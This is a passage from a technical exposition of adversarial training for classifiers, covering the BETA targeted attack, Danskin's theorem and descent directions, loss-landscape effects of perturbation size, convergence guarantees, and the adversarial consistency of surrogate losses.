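The exact largest cross-entropy in the ball, divided by ln 2, is an upper bound on the adversarial zero-one loss, even if the classifier is right at the point where the maximum occurs. In the linear example, the bound is 0.970/0.693 = 1.40, and the adversarial zero-one loss is 1. Robey and colleagues also claim that the usual relaxation "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers", which is too strong if the relaxation uses this exact maximum.

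Using cross-entropy for both players loosens the bound. If the probabilities A were the worst in some ball by cross-entropy, and the network classified every point in the ball correctly, the bound would be 2.207/0.693 = 3.18 even though the example has no adversarial error. The objective that Robey and colleagues propose also gives a valid bound, which can never be larger than the usual one because the loss at the attacker's point cannot exceed the largest loss in the ball. In the linear example, their bound is 0.920/0.693 = 1.33 instead of 1.40. Both guarantees assume an exact search, which neither method achieves with a few gradient steps.

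Their criticism applies better to evaluation. An attack that maximises cross-entropy exactly can still miss perturbed inputs that the model misclassifies, so the measured robust accuracy can be too high however much computation the attack uses.

### The BETA attack

The algorithm that follows from this formulation is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For one image, it works as follows.

1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class j.
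2. Take T gradient steps that increase M_j for each of them, projecting back into the ball and the legal pixel range after every step.
3. Return the perturbation with the largest M_j.

BETA adversarial training updates the network using the gradient of the cross-entropy at the point the attack returns. On CIFAR-10 the attack needs nine searches per image, so ten steps per search require 90 gradients, compared with 10 for PGD. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it would need 999 searches.

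In 2019, Sven Gowal and other researchers proposed MultiTargeted, an attack based on nearly the same idea, which also runs a separate search for each wrong class. Robey and colleagues credit that work with finding that such attacks estimate robustness more accurately, but point out that its theory covers only linear functions and that Gowal and colleagues did not use the attack for training. Mianjy and Arora (2024) also give the attacker a different loss, a "reflected" cross-entropy for two classes.

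Searching separately for each rival class has an advantage over following the smallest margin, because a gradient step on the smallest margin moves towards whichever rival is currently ahead, even if another class would be easier to reach. Margin losses also keep their slope when the network is very confident. By contrast, the slope of the logistic loss at a margin of 110 is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to zero in single precision, so a PGD attack on that loss would not move. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant could therefore make a network look robust without changing its predictions.

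Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine leading networks from RobustBench, with 30 steps and one start for each class. BETA was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on average, and it left accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher. On the strongest network, accuracy was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. But APGD-T, with the same number of steps and one start, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine networks, so the results support attacking one class at a time more than they support BETA in particular.

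Even a margin-based attack can exaggerate the difference between two training methods. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares a new method with TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. Under 40-step PGD with a margin loss, the new method had an accuracy of 57.28% and TRADES had 55.92%. Under AutoAttack, the accuracies were 55.79% and 55.19%, so the new method's lead fell from 1.36 points to 0.60.

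Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. The table gives each run's accuracy at the checkpoint that did best on validation data. MART is another variant of adversarial training, and the number after each method's name is how many attack steps it used during training.

| Training | Clean (%) | 10-step PGD (%) | 40-step PGD (%) | 10-step BETA (%) | APGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
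| PGD, 10 | 83.71 | 46.74 | 45.91 | 43.64 | 44.36 |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64 | 47.85 | 47.76 | 44.31 | 43.34 |
| MART, 10 | 78.80 | 49.08 | 48.41 | 44.81 | 45.00 |
| BETA, 5 | 87.02 | 44.02 | 43.94 | 42.62 | 41.44 |
| BETA, 10 | 85.37 | 45.67 | 45.22 | 44.54 | 44.32 |
| BETA, 20 | 82.11 | 49.96 | 49.20 | 46.91 | 45.27 |

Against the PGD-trained network, ten steps of BETA find errors on 2.27% more of the images than 40 steps of PGD. Some of this gain may come from BETA running nine searches per image instead of one. When Mądry and colleagues earlier replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss in a single search, their network's accuracy did not fall, which suggests that changing the loss alone makes little difference.

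Correcting the objective during training changes robust accuracy very little. With ten steps, the BETA-trained and PGD-trained networks have almost the same accuracy under APGD, at 44.32% and 44.36%. When each network is judged by its lowest score under any attack in the table, BETA training leads by 0.68 points, but the results include no measure of variation between runs. BETA training also gives 1.66 points more clean accuracy, but its attack needs nine times as many gradients.

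The difference is larger at the end of training, when the PGD-trained network shows robust overfitting, a decline in robust accuracy on new images. Its lowest score for the final checkpoint is 39.45%, compared with 44.12% for ten-step BETA training. The APGD figures for the final checkpoints need some caution, because the PGD-trained network has 42.62% accuracy under APGD and 39.90% under ten-step PGD, although APGD is meant to be the stronger attack.

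## The gradient step on the model

After an attack has perturbed each example, the trainer updates the parameters with the loss gradient at the perturbed inputs, treating the perturbations as constants. This leaves out the fact that the worst perturbation depends on the parameters and can change when they do. A theorem John Danskin published in 1966 shows when the result is still the exact gradient of the worst-case loss.

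### Danskin's theorem

For a single example, write F(θ) for the worst-case loss, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the ball. Let F′(θ; h) be its directional derivative, the rate at which F changes as the parameters start to move in the direction h. Danskin's theorem gives

F′(θ; h) = max of h·∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), over all maximisers δ*.

The theorem needs a compact set of perturbations and a loss whose gradient in θ exists and varies continuously with both θ and δ.

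The proof compares the loss before and after a short move from θ to θ + th. The new maximum is at least as high as the new loss at any of the old maximisers, so F rises at least as fast as the loss at any of them. For the upper bound, let δ_t be a maximiser after the move. Before the move, the loss at δ_t was at most F(θ), so F has risen by no more than the loss at δ_t has. As t shrinks, δ_t approaches the set of old maximisers, so in the limit F rises no faster than the largest rate among them, which is the rate in the formula.

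If there is only one maximiser, the formula reduces to h·∇_θ L, so the gradient of F is the loss gradient at the worst point and the usual update uses the correct gradient. For example, if L = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1 and θ between 0 and 1, the worst perturbation is δ = θ, so F(θ) = θ²/2, which has slope θ. Differentiating L with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which equals θ at the worst perturbation. The worst perturbation changes with θ, but this has no first-order effect on the loss because the derivative of L with respect to δ is zero there.

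### The disputed corollary

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion that covers any number of maximisers. Their corollary states that if g is the parameter gradient at one maximiser and is not zero, then −g is a descent direction for F. Their proof applies Danskin's theorem to the direction +g. The chosen maximiser is among those in the theorem's formula, so F′(θ; g) is at least g·g, which is positive. F therefore rises along g, and they conclude that it falls along −g.

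The last step is wrong because reversing the direction is guaranteed to reverse the sign of the rate of change only where a function is smooth, and a maximum has a kink wherever two maximisers with different gradients tie. Let g be the gradient at one maximiser. By Danskin's theorem, the worst-case loss F changes along −g at a rate equal to minus the smallest inner product between g and the gradients at the maximisers. This rate is negative only if all these inner products are positive. If any is negative, F rises along −g as well as along g.

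*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that the update can increase the worst-case loss at any learning rate. Cevher, one of the paper's co-authors, uses a simpler case in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). If L = θδ and δ lies between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is F(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update moves θ in the negative direction, which increases |θ|.

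This case is a mild counterexample to the corollary, because θ = 0 is already the minimum and no direction could have reduced the worst-case loss. With two parameters, the update can increase the worst-case loss even when another direction would reduce it.

### Two tied perturbations

Suppose two perturbations, A and B, tie for the largest loss, and their parameter gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). The table shows how fast each loss changes along four directions.

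| Direction of the step | Loss at A | Loss at B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the gradient at A, (−1, 0) | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Minus the gradient at B, (2, −1) | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| Minus their average, (0.5, −0.5) | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Minus the shortest vector, (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Whichever perturbation the attack returns, the standard update raises the maximum at rate 2, and averaging the two gradients equally doesn't lower it either. A direction that does lower it comes from the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to 1. With weight λ on the gradient at A, the average is (3λ − 2, 1 − λ). Its squared length is smallest at λ = 0.7, which gives (0.1, 0.3).

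If the shortest vector p in the convex hull of the tied losses' gradients is not zero, a small enough step along −p lowers every tied loss. If some gradient g had an inner product with p smaller than p·p, moving from p a little way towards g would give a shorter vector in the hull. So every gradient's inner product with p is at least p·p, and every tied loss falls at least that fast along −p. If p is zero, no direction lowers all the tied losses.

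Exact ties are rare among randomly chosen parameters, but near-ties also matter because training takes steps of finite size. If A exceeds B by s and the losses are linear, a step of size η along the negative gradient at A lowers A by η and raises B by 2η, so the maximum rises whenever η is more than s/2. Minimising a maximum also tends to produce ties, because lowering the largest loss eventually brings it level with the next largest.

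Repeated updates can still make progress. If we start at a tie with η = 0.1 and at each step follow the gradient at whichever perturbation has the higher loss, the first step raises the maximum by 0.2. After ten steps, though, the maximum is 0.1 below where it started, the same decrease as ten steps along the shortest vector would give. Seven of the ten steps used A and three used B, so alternating reproduced the weights 0.7 and 0.3 without computing them.

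In a convex problem, such as adversarial training of a linear model, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss. A small enough step in the opposite direction moves the parameters closer to the minimiser, even when it raises the loss. Deep networks lack this guarantee because their outer problem is not convex.

### Searching for a true descent direction

Latorre and colleagues based a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on the correct reading of the theorem. DDi runs a separate attack to find each of several perturbations and computes the parameter gradient at each one. It then takes the shortest vector in the convex hull of these gradients, rescales it to a fixed length, and steps in the opposite direction. This direction is guaranteed to lower the losses only at the perturbations the attacks found.

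On a synthetic problem, DDi found better directions than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that robustness rose more steeply early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that training was more stable, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, which come closest to the theorem's assumptions. PGD training still performed better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which most practitioners use. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this, and Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

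Near-ties are not rare enough to explain this. The landscape experiments of Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with nearly equal losses, and Cevher's slides for a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues show the same pattern. But a near-tie is harmful only if the parameter gradients also conflict, as they do at A and B. If the same change to the weights lowers the loss at both perturbations, either gradient will do. An update also averages over a batch, so a conflict within one example may be too small to change the update's direction much. The results on standard networks suggest that harmful conflicts are uncommon or that later steps correct them, but don't show which.

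DDi also appeared to work very well on text. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) explained this apparent success in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words. "Normalised" in the table means that training rescaled the gradient, as DDi does.

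| Training | Clean (%) | TextFooler (%) | PWWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 17.82 | 20.42 |
| Ordinary, scores multiplied afterwards | 88.96 | 54.35 | 59.29 |
| Ordinary, normalised | 88.56 | 47.22 | 53.03 |
| PGD on embeddings | 88.24 | 19.92 | 26.70 |
| PGD on embeddings, normalised | 88.59 | 58.02 | 64.45 |
| DDi | 87.90 | 56.54 | 61.07 |

DDi tripled the accuracy under attack, but so did multiplying an ordinary network's scores by a large constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Normalising the gradient made the networks almost completely confident (99.97% on average for DDi), so the attacks could no longer detect which changes were helping. When Raina and colleagues recalibrated the confidence before attacking, most of the apparent robustness disappeared. The descent direction therefore added little on text. The image results may have a different cause, but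 a comparison of DDi with PGD training should use attacks that don't depend on the scale of the scores.

### When the attack misses the maximum

Danskin's theorem describes gradients at exact maximisers, which PGD rarely finds. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to losses with kinks in the parameters, such as those of ReLU networks, and shows that a valid gradient requires at least one optimal perturbation. A suboptimal perturbation can give a useless direction, or even a zero gradient that stops training. The gradient partly vanished in the small network with two hidden units, where at the wrong end of the interval it was zero for the one coefficient that caused the error.

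Mądry and colleagues argue that training will not encounter the points where ReLU units are not differentiable, because those points have measure zero. For an attack that finds only a local maximum, they apply Danskin's theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which that point is the global maximum. If it is the only maximiser in that set, the update lowers the worst loss there, but the loss elsewhere in the ball may rise. Their main evidence is that the loss at PGD's perturbations fell steadily throughout training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

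*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that adversarial training converges with approximate maximisers. It measures how far an attack is from finished by how much a linear approximation to the loss could still rise within the ball. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the input throughout the ball, so there is a single peak, ties cannot occur, and a small measured value means that the attack is close to the true maximum. Real networks violate this assumption, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima.

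### Larger balls and rougher landscapes

The kinks become sharper as the ball grows. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, assume that the parameter gradient of the ordinary loss changes smoothly, by at most A per unit of change in the parameters and B per unit of change in the input. They prove that the gradients of the worst-case loss at two parameter settings θ₁ and θ₂ differ by at most

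A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB.

The second term remains even when the two settings are almost identical. A tiny change in the parameters can move the worst point from one side of the ball to the other, a distance of 2ε, which changes the gradient abruptly.

Their example has one parameter, θ, the input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)). The worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^(θ + ε|θ|)), which has a kink at θ = 0. At ε = 0.6 the slope is 0.2 just left of the kink and 0.8 just right of it. Both are positive, so gradient descent still moves through the kink towards negative θ, where the classifier is correct. At ε = 1.2 the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the worst-case loss is smallest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that, for linear models with three or more classes, setting all the weights to zero similarly minimises the worst-case loss when ε is above some value.

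Gradients also need not shrink near the minimum. The slope of |θ| has size 1 everywhere except at zero, so gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.1 alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever once it reaches 0.05. For stochastic gradient descent with a suitable constant step size, Liu and colleagues show that the long-run probability of a gradient longer than γεB is at most 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), for γ of at least 2. This bound is trivial at γ = 2, where it equals 1, and falls to about 5% at γ = 10. Because it is an upper bound, it allows for large gradients late in training but does not prove that they occur.

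Liu and colleagues studied ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ε between 0 and 8/255. During the first 2,000 batches, a larger ε produced smaller gradients, and the networks took longer to leave the region around their initial weights. In the last 2,000 batches, a larger ε produced larger gradients, while ordinary training ended with gradients close to zero. Adversarial training also led to sharper minima. When they moved the weights both ways along the direction of greatest curvature, the PGD perturbations at the two ends differed greatly, whereas moving the weights the same distance in a random direction barely changed the perturbations. This supports the explanation that the curvature comes from worst-case points that jump as the weights change.

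The slow start may also explain why the smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues learned to predict only one class. In a narrow ReLU network, every unit in a layer can switch off for all the training images. No gradient passes back through such a layer, and its output no longer depends on the input, so the network predicts the same class for every training image, perturbed or not. Liu and colleagues found this more often in small networks and at large ε.

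To remedy this, they start with ε at or near zero and raise it gradually, as Gowal and colleagues did for interval bounds. This adds no computation. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, raising ε along a cosine curve reduced the error under the strongest attack they tried from 19.58% to 16.78%, and made training less sensitive to the learning rate. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a linear increase reduced this error from 57.26% to 55.69%. They also combined three networks saved at different points in training, which lowered the error to 50.98% even with a constant ε. Adding the gradual increase lowered it by only another 0.3 to 0.4 points, so most of the combined method's improvement on this network came from the ensemble.

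### Alternating updates that never settle

Adversarial training can also fail to converge when the attacker and the classifier each solve their own problem perfectly. Balcan and colleagues studied it in 2023 as a game in which the two take turns choosing the best response to the other's last move. They proved that for a linear classifier with robust and non-robust features, this process may never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

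The linear example with x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and ε = 0.6 shows how this can happen. Suppose training responds to each attack by setting the weights to the vector of Euclidean length 1 that gives the perturbed input the largest margin. If the second weight is positive, the attacker moves the input to (0.4, −0.1). The second feature is now negative, so training changes the weights to (0.97, −0.24). The attacker then moves the input to (0.4, 1.1), and the weights become (0.34, 0.94). The next attack returns the input to (0.4, −0.1), and the cycle repeats. The worst-case margins of the two classifiers are 0.12 and 0.04. The weights (1, 0) would give 0.4, but training never reaches them.

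The cycle arises because the classifier fits completely to one set of perturbations before the attacker responds. Ordinary adversarial training computes a new attack before every small update, so in this example the second weight would hover around zero, within a distance set by the learning rate, and would settle if the learning rate decreased. The risk of cycling is greater when a trainer computes perturbations once and trains on them for many steps.

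### What convergence proofs cover

Linear models have the strongest guarantees, because the worst-case perturbation can be computed exactly and the outer problem is convex. Li and colleagues analyzed gradient descent on separable data, with ℓ2 perturbations small enough that some linear boundary still classifies every perturbed example correctly. They showed that the weights converge in direction to those of the boundary with the largest ℓ2 margin. After T steps the error in direction is roughly 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for training on clean data.

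The earliest guarantees for non-linear networks relied on extreme width. With enough hidden units and a suitable initialisation, the weights barely move during training, and the network behaves almost like a linear function of its parameters. Gao and colleagues used this in 2019 to prove that adversarial training reaches a small robust training loss. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) reports that the 2019 result needs smooth activations and a width exponential in the number of inputs. Even a factor of 1.1 per input would mean about 10³² units for an MNIST image. A 2020 result by Zhang and colleagues covers ReLU networks and reduces the width to a polynomial. Both results bound the training loss only against the attack used in training, and neither covers how well that attack searches the ball.

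Mianjy and Arora analyse the attack as well, and their result holds for any width. Their network has m hidden units with the leaky ReLU activation max(αz, z), where α is between 0 and 1. Training changes the first-layer weights W, while the output weights stay fixed at +κ or −κ. The attacker uses ℓ2 PGD and maximises a reflected loss,

−ln(1 + e^m̂), where m̂ is the margin,

while the trainer minimises the usual logistic loss.

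An exact search would find the same worst point with either loss, but the reflected loss, like the margin losses used in other attacks, does not flatten out when the classifier is confident and correct. It is also concave in the margin, which is required for the proof.

The attack theorem applies only when some perturbation fools the network by a clear amount. With W rescaled to length 1, the margin must be −β or lower, where β is at least 2ε(1 − α)κ√m. Let s = 1/(1 + e^m̂), which is at least 1/2 for an error. After T steps of size η, the value of s at the best perturbation is at most twice its value at the perturbation PGD finds, plus 4ε²/(ηT). The network might still classify the input correctly under PGD's perturbation. If the best perturbation only just causes an error, the bound guarantees only that s is at least about 1/4 at PGD's perturbation, which allows a margin of up to about ln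 3, or 1.1. That is enough for the training proof, because training drives the average of s towards zero.

The condition on β comes from the bends in the activation. If α = 1, the network is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, and β can be zero. Otherwise, units that switch between the two slopes can point the attack in the wrong direction, and only a sufficiently strong adversarial example outweighs their effect. Mianjy and Arora state that a small enough κ allows any positive β, but shrinking κ also shrinks the network's output in the same proportion, so the threshold on β stays the same fraction of the largest margin the network could produce.

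The training guarantee assumes that every input has length at most R and that a linear boundary separates the classes with every example at least γ away, where γ is greater than ε. To bring the probability of a β-strong adversarial example below 2q, training needs a number of updates proportional to 1/((γ − ε)²q²), each on a new example. Each update needs a number of attack steps proportional to ε²/q if the weights stay bounded. But the weights can grow, and larger weights require smaller attack steps, so in the worst case the total computation grows like 1/((γ − ε)⁴q⁵).

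The argument resembles the classical proof for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Each update increases the overlap between W and an ideal set of weights by an amount proportional to s and to γ − ε, while the squared length of W grows by at most a constant. Since the overlap cannot exceed the length, the sum of s over T updates can grow only like √T, so the average of s must shrink. This part of the argument holds for any attack that stays inside the ball. The attack theorem then extends the result from the perturbations PGD finds to the true worst case.

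In the linear case, the bound on the number of updates is 128(R + ε)²/((γ − ε)²q²). With R = 1, γ = 0.2 and q = 0.05, the bound for an adversarial error of at most 10% is about 6.2 million updates at ε = 0.1 and about 27 million at ε = 0.15. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data do not need a neural network, because a linear classifier can already be robust on them.

The experiment tested the reflected loss on MNIST zeros and ones, using a ReLU network with 100 hidden units. The table gives the error under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, averaged over ten runs.

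| Training | Error under PGD (%) | Error under reflected PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 | 25.6 |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| ℓ∞ PGD, reflected | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| ℓ2 PGD | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| ℓ2 PGD, reflected | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Standard ℓ2 PGD found almost no errors in the ordinary network because it takes raw gradient steps, which become tiny when the network is confident. PGD on the reflected loss found errors on a quarter of the images. Reflecting the loss did not change the results of FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. Training with the weaker, standard ℓ2 attack still reduced the error under the reflected attack from 25.6% to 3.4%. Mianjy and Arora conclude that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack, though catastrophic overfitting shows that it does not always do so.

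The CIFAR-10 experiments used a deep residual network and replaced the two-class loss with one that made the attacker raise the probability of the most likely wrong class. The reflection made almost no difference. With 16 attack steps at ε = 8/255, accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts was 48.79% with the reflected loss and 48.92% without it. The number of steps mattered far more, since two-step training reached only about 20%.

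The theorem does not explain the CIFAR-10 results, because colour photographs do not satisfy its assumption of linear separability and deep networks train all their layers. For such networks, the evidence that the gradient step works is still the steady fall in training loss and the accuracy that remains under strong attacks.

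## Does minimising the surrogate minimise the adversarial error?

The adversarial error might stay above its minimum even if training can bring the average surrogate loss arbitrarily close to its own minimum. This could happen even when the attack always finds the worst point in the ball and the classifier can be any measurable function, unrestricted by architecture.

A loss φ is adversarially consistent for a data distribution if, for every sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk (the average worst-case loss over the distribution) approaches its minimum, the adversarial error also approaches its minimum. A loss is simply called adversarially consistent if this holds for every distribution. Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary consistency.

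### One input at a time

Without an adversary, each input is a separate problem. Write η for the probability that an input x has the label +1. A score of α at x then has an average loss of

C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α),

which is the conditional risk. The best classifier minimises it at every input separately. For the logistic loss and η = 0.7, the best score is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the minimal conditional risk, written C*_φ(0.7), is 0.611.

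Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative derivative. The slope of the conditional risk at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above 1/2, this slope is negative, so the best score is positive and predicts the likelier label. If η is below 1/2, the signs reverse. At η = 1/2, both predictions have the same error. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet this condition. A convex loss with slope −2 just left of zero and −1 just right of it is not consistent, because its best score is 0 for every η between 1/3 and 2/3.

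With an adversary, the loss at x depends on the lowest and highest scores in the ball around x, so the score at one input can affect the loss at every input within ε of it. Take two equally common inputs less than ε apart, with η = 0.9 at one and 0.1 at the other. Without an adversary, the best predictions are +1 and −1, which give an error of 10%. Under attack, the same predictions give an error of 100%, because the adversary can move any example to the input where the prediction is wrong for its label. Predicting +1 everywhere gives an adversarial error of 50%, which is the lowest possible.

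A score of exactly zero counts here as a prediction of −1. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem with counting it as an error for both labels, as some earlier work did. If both labels are equally likely at an input, a score of zero minimises every convex loss there. Counting it as an error for both labels would make the error 1 instead of 1/2, so no convex loss would be consistent, even without an adversary.

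### A counterexample with tiny scores

Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. Their example puts all the data at a single input, with both labels equally likely. In a later version, both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε, and the classifier f_n has the score 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where the score is −1/n.

An adversary can reach the centre from every point in the ball, so it can move any example with label +1 to the centre and any example with label −1 to a point away from the centre. The worst margin is −1/n in both cases, so the surrogate risk is φ(−1/n). For the logistic loss, this is 0.744 at n = 10, 0.698 at n = 100 and 0.694 at n = 1,000, and it approaches φ(0), or 0.693, as n grows. No classifier can have a surrogate risk below φ(0), because a convex loss has at least that conditional risk on evenly mixed labels even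 without an adversary.

The surrogate risk therefore approaches its minimum, but the adversarial error is 100% for every n. A classifier that predicts +1 everywhere would have an adversarial error of only 50%.

A continuous score that dips from 1/n to −1/n in a small region around the centre gives the same result as the jump at a single point. The result holds because the best score for a convex loss on evenly mixed labels is zero, and arbitrarily small changes to a score of zero can flip the prediction. In ordinary classification these flips don't change the error rate, since both predictions are wrong half the time, but an adversary who can reach both predictions can make every example wrong.

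The sequence converges to a score of zero everywhere, which gives a prediction of −1 for every input and has the lowest possible adversarial error. Checking only exact minimisers of the surrogate would therefore miss the failure, although such a check is enough in ordinary classification.

### Losses that keep scores away from zero

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that this is the only obstacle. A continuous, non-increasing, non-negative loss that tends to zero for large margins is adversarially consistent exactly when

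C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0).

The left side is the lowest value of ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α). The condition therefore requires that, when the two labels are equally likely, some nonzero score has a lower average loss than a score of zero.

A convex loss φ cannot satisfy this condition, because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is never below φ(0), its value at the midpoint. Some non-convex losses do satisfy it, including the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid loss. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at margin ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. The shifted sigmoid loss is 1/(1 + e^(α − τ)), with τ > 0.

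| Loss | φ(0) | C*_φ(1/2) | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, no shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

The unshifted sigmoid loss shows that giving up convexity is not enough. Its values at α and −α always add up to 1, so when both labels are equally likely, every score has the same expected loss, including scores near zero. Shifting the curve to the right raises the loss at zero but leaves its limits unchanged.

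Frank and Niles-Weed show that the condition holds exactly when the best scores stay at least some fixed distance from zero, whatever η is. For the ρ-margin loss that distance is ρ, and for the shifted sigmoid the best score is always infinite. In the counterexample, f_n has a ρ-margin risk of 1 for every n, while a constant score of ρ has a risk of 1/2. The sequence therefore doesn't approach the minimum ρ-margin risk, so it isn't a counterexample for this loss.

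Meunier and colleagues had already shown that shifted losses of this kind are calibrated, meaning that minimising them minimises the adversarial error when all the data lie at one input. With an adversary, calibration is necessary for consistency but could not be assumed to be sufficient. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that the shifted losses were consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed it.

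These losses are harder to train with. The ρ-margin loss is flat for negative margins, so a misclassified example provides no gradient, which is the problem surrogates were meant to solve. The shifted sigmoid with τ = 1 has a slope of only about 0.00002 at a margin of −10. Consistency assumes that training reaches the minimum, but gradient descent on these losses may get stuck far from it.

### Data for which convex losses work

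The counterexample is unusual because its two classes are indistinguishable. Whether a convex loss fails on more ordinary data depends on the adversarial Bayes classifiers, which are the classifiers with the lowest possible adversarial error. At least one always exists, and there may be many.

We represent each classifier by the set of inputs for which it predicts +1. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, defines two adversarial Bayes classifiers as equivalent up to degeneracy if every set between their intersection and their union is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. One can then reassign the inputs on which they disagree in any way without raising the adversarial error. If all adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent in this sense, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

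One of Frank's examples shows the harmless kind of disagreement. Class −1 has density 1/5 on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4, class +1 has density 3/5 on the rest of the interval from −1 to 1, and ε = 1/8. Predicting +1 everywhere has an adversarial error of 10%. Switching the prediction to −1 on any set of inputs between −1/8 and 1/8 does not change this error, because the adversary can still move the class −1 examples out of that set, and the class +1 examples are too far away to be moved into it.

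On the uniform ball, by contrast, predicting +1 everywhere and predicting −1 everywhere both have the lowest adversarial error, 50%. Predicting +1 everywhere except at the centre lies between these two classifiers but has an error of 100%. The counterexample makes the same predictions as this third classifier.

Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proved that for data with a probability density ("absolutely continuous" data), a standard convex loss such as the hinge or logistic loss is adversarially consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

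Two equally common Gaussian classes with the same variance meet this condition only when ε is less than half the distance between their means. For means of −1 and 1, the limit is ε = 1.

| ε | Adversarial error with the threshold at 0 (%) | Lowest possible (%) | Convex losses consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 | Yes |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | No |
| 1.2 | 57.9 | 50.0 | No |

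At ε = 1.2, the best classifiers ignore the input and always predict the same class, which can be either one. Some classifiers between these two constant classifiers are worse, such as the one with its threshold at 0.

The failure can occur even when the score f(x) = θx has a single parameter. With ε = 1.2 and a positive starting θ, small gradient steps on the worst-case logistic loss shrink θ towards zero. The surrogate risk falls from 0.704 at θ = 0.1 to 0.694 at θ = 0.01, close to its minimum of 0.693. But the adversarial error stays at 57.9%, because the sign of the score at each input is the same for every positive θ.

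Two Gaussians with the same mean and different variances never cause this failure. For any ε, the wider class is more likely far enough from the mean, so predicting it there does better than either constant classifier. Frank also cites a distribution whose adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique for any positive ε, although its ordinary Bayes classifier, which minimises ordinary error, is unique. It is not yet known which well-behaved distributions have a unique adversarial Bayes classifier.

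In one dimension, a boundary condition helps to find these classifiers. Suppose a classifier predicts +1 just to the right of a point a. Moving a slightly to the right exposes the class +1 examples at a + ε to attack and protects the class −1 examples at a − ε. At the best boundary the two effects balance, so

p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε),

where p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the two classes. Frank proved that, if the data have a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier in one dimension is equivalent to one made of intervals longer than 2ε. Comparing the candidates that satisfy the boundary condition therefore finds them all, up to degeneracy. No such method exists yet for higher dimensions.

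The uniform ball and the Gaussians both contradict an earlier preprint, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022). It stated that every consistent loss is also adversarially consistent if the data have a density.

### Letting the attacker move first

The proofs need some way to return to one input at a time, and a minimax theorem provides it. In adversarial training, the classifier commits first and the attacker responds. Now reverse the order. The attacker first moves every example by at most ε, without knowing the classifier, and the learner then picks the best classifier for the moved data. Moving second cannot hurt the learner, so the error in this game is at most the lowest adversarial error. The theorem, which Pydi and Jog first proved in 2021 for the zero-one loss, states that the two are equal:

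lowest adversarial error = highest, over all allowed moves of the data, of the lowest ordinary error on the moved data.

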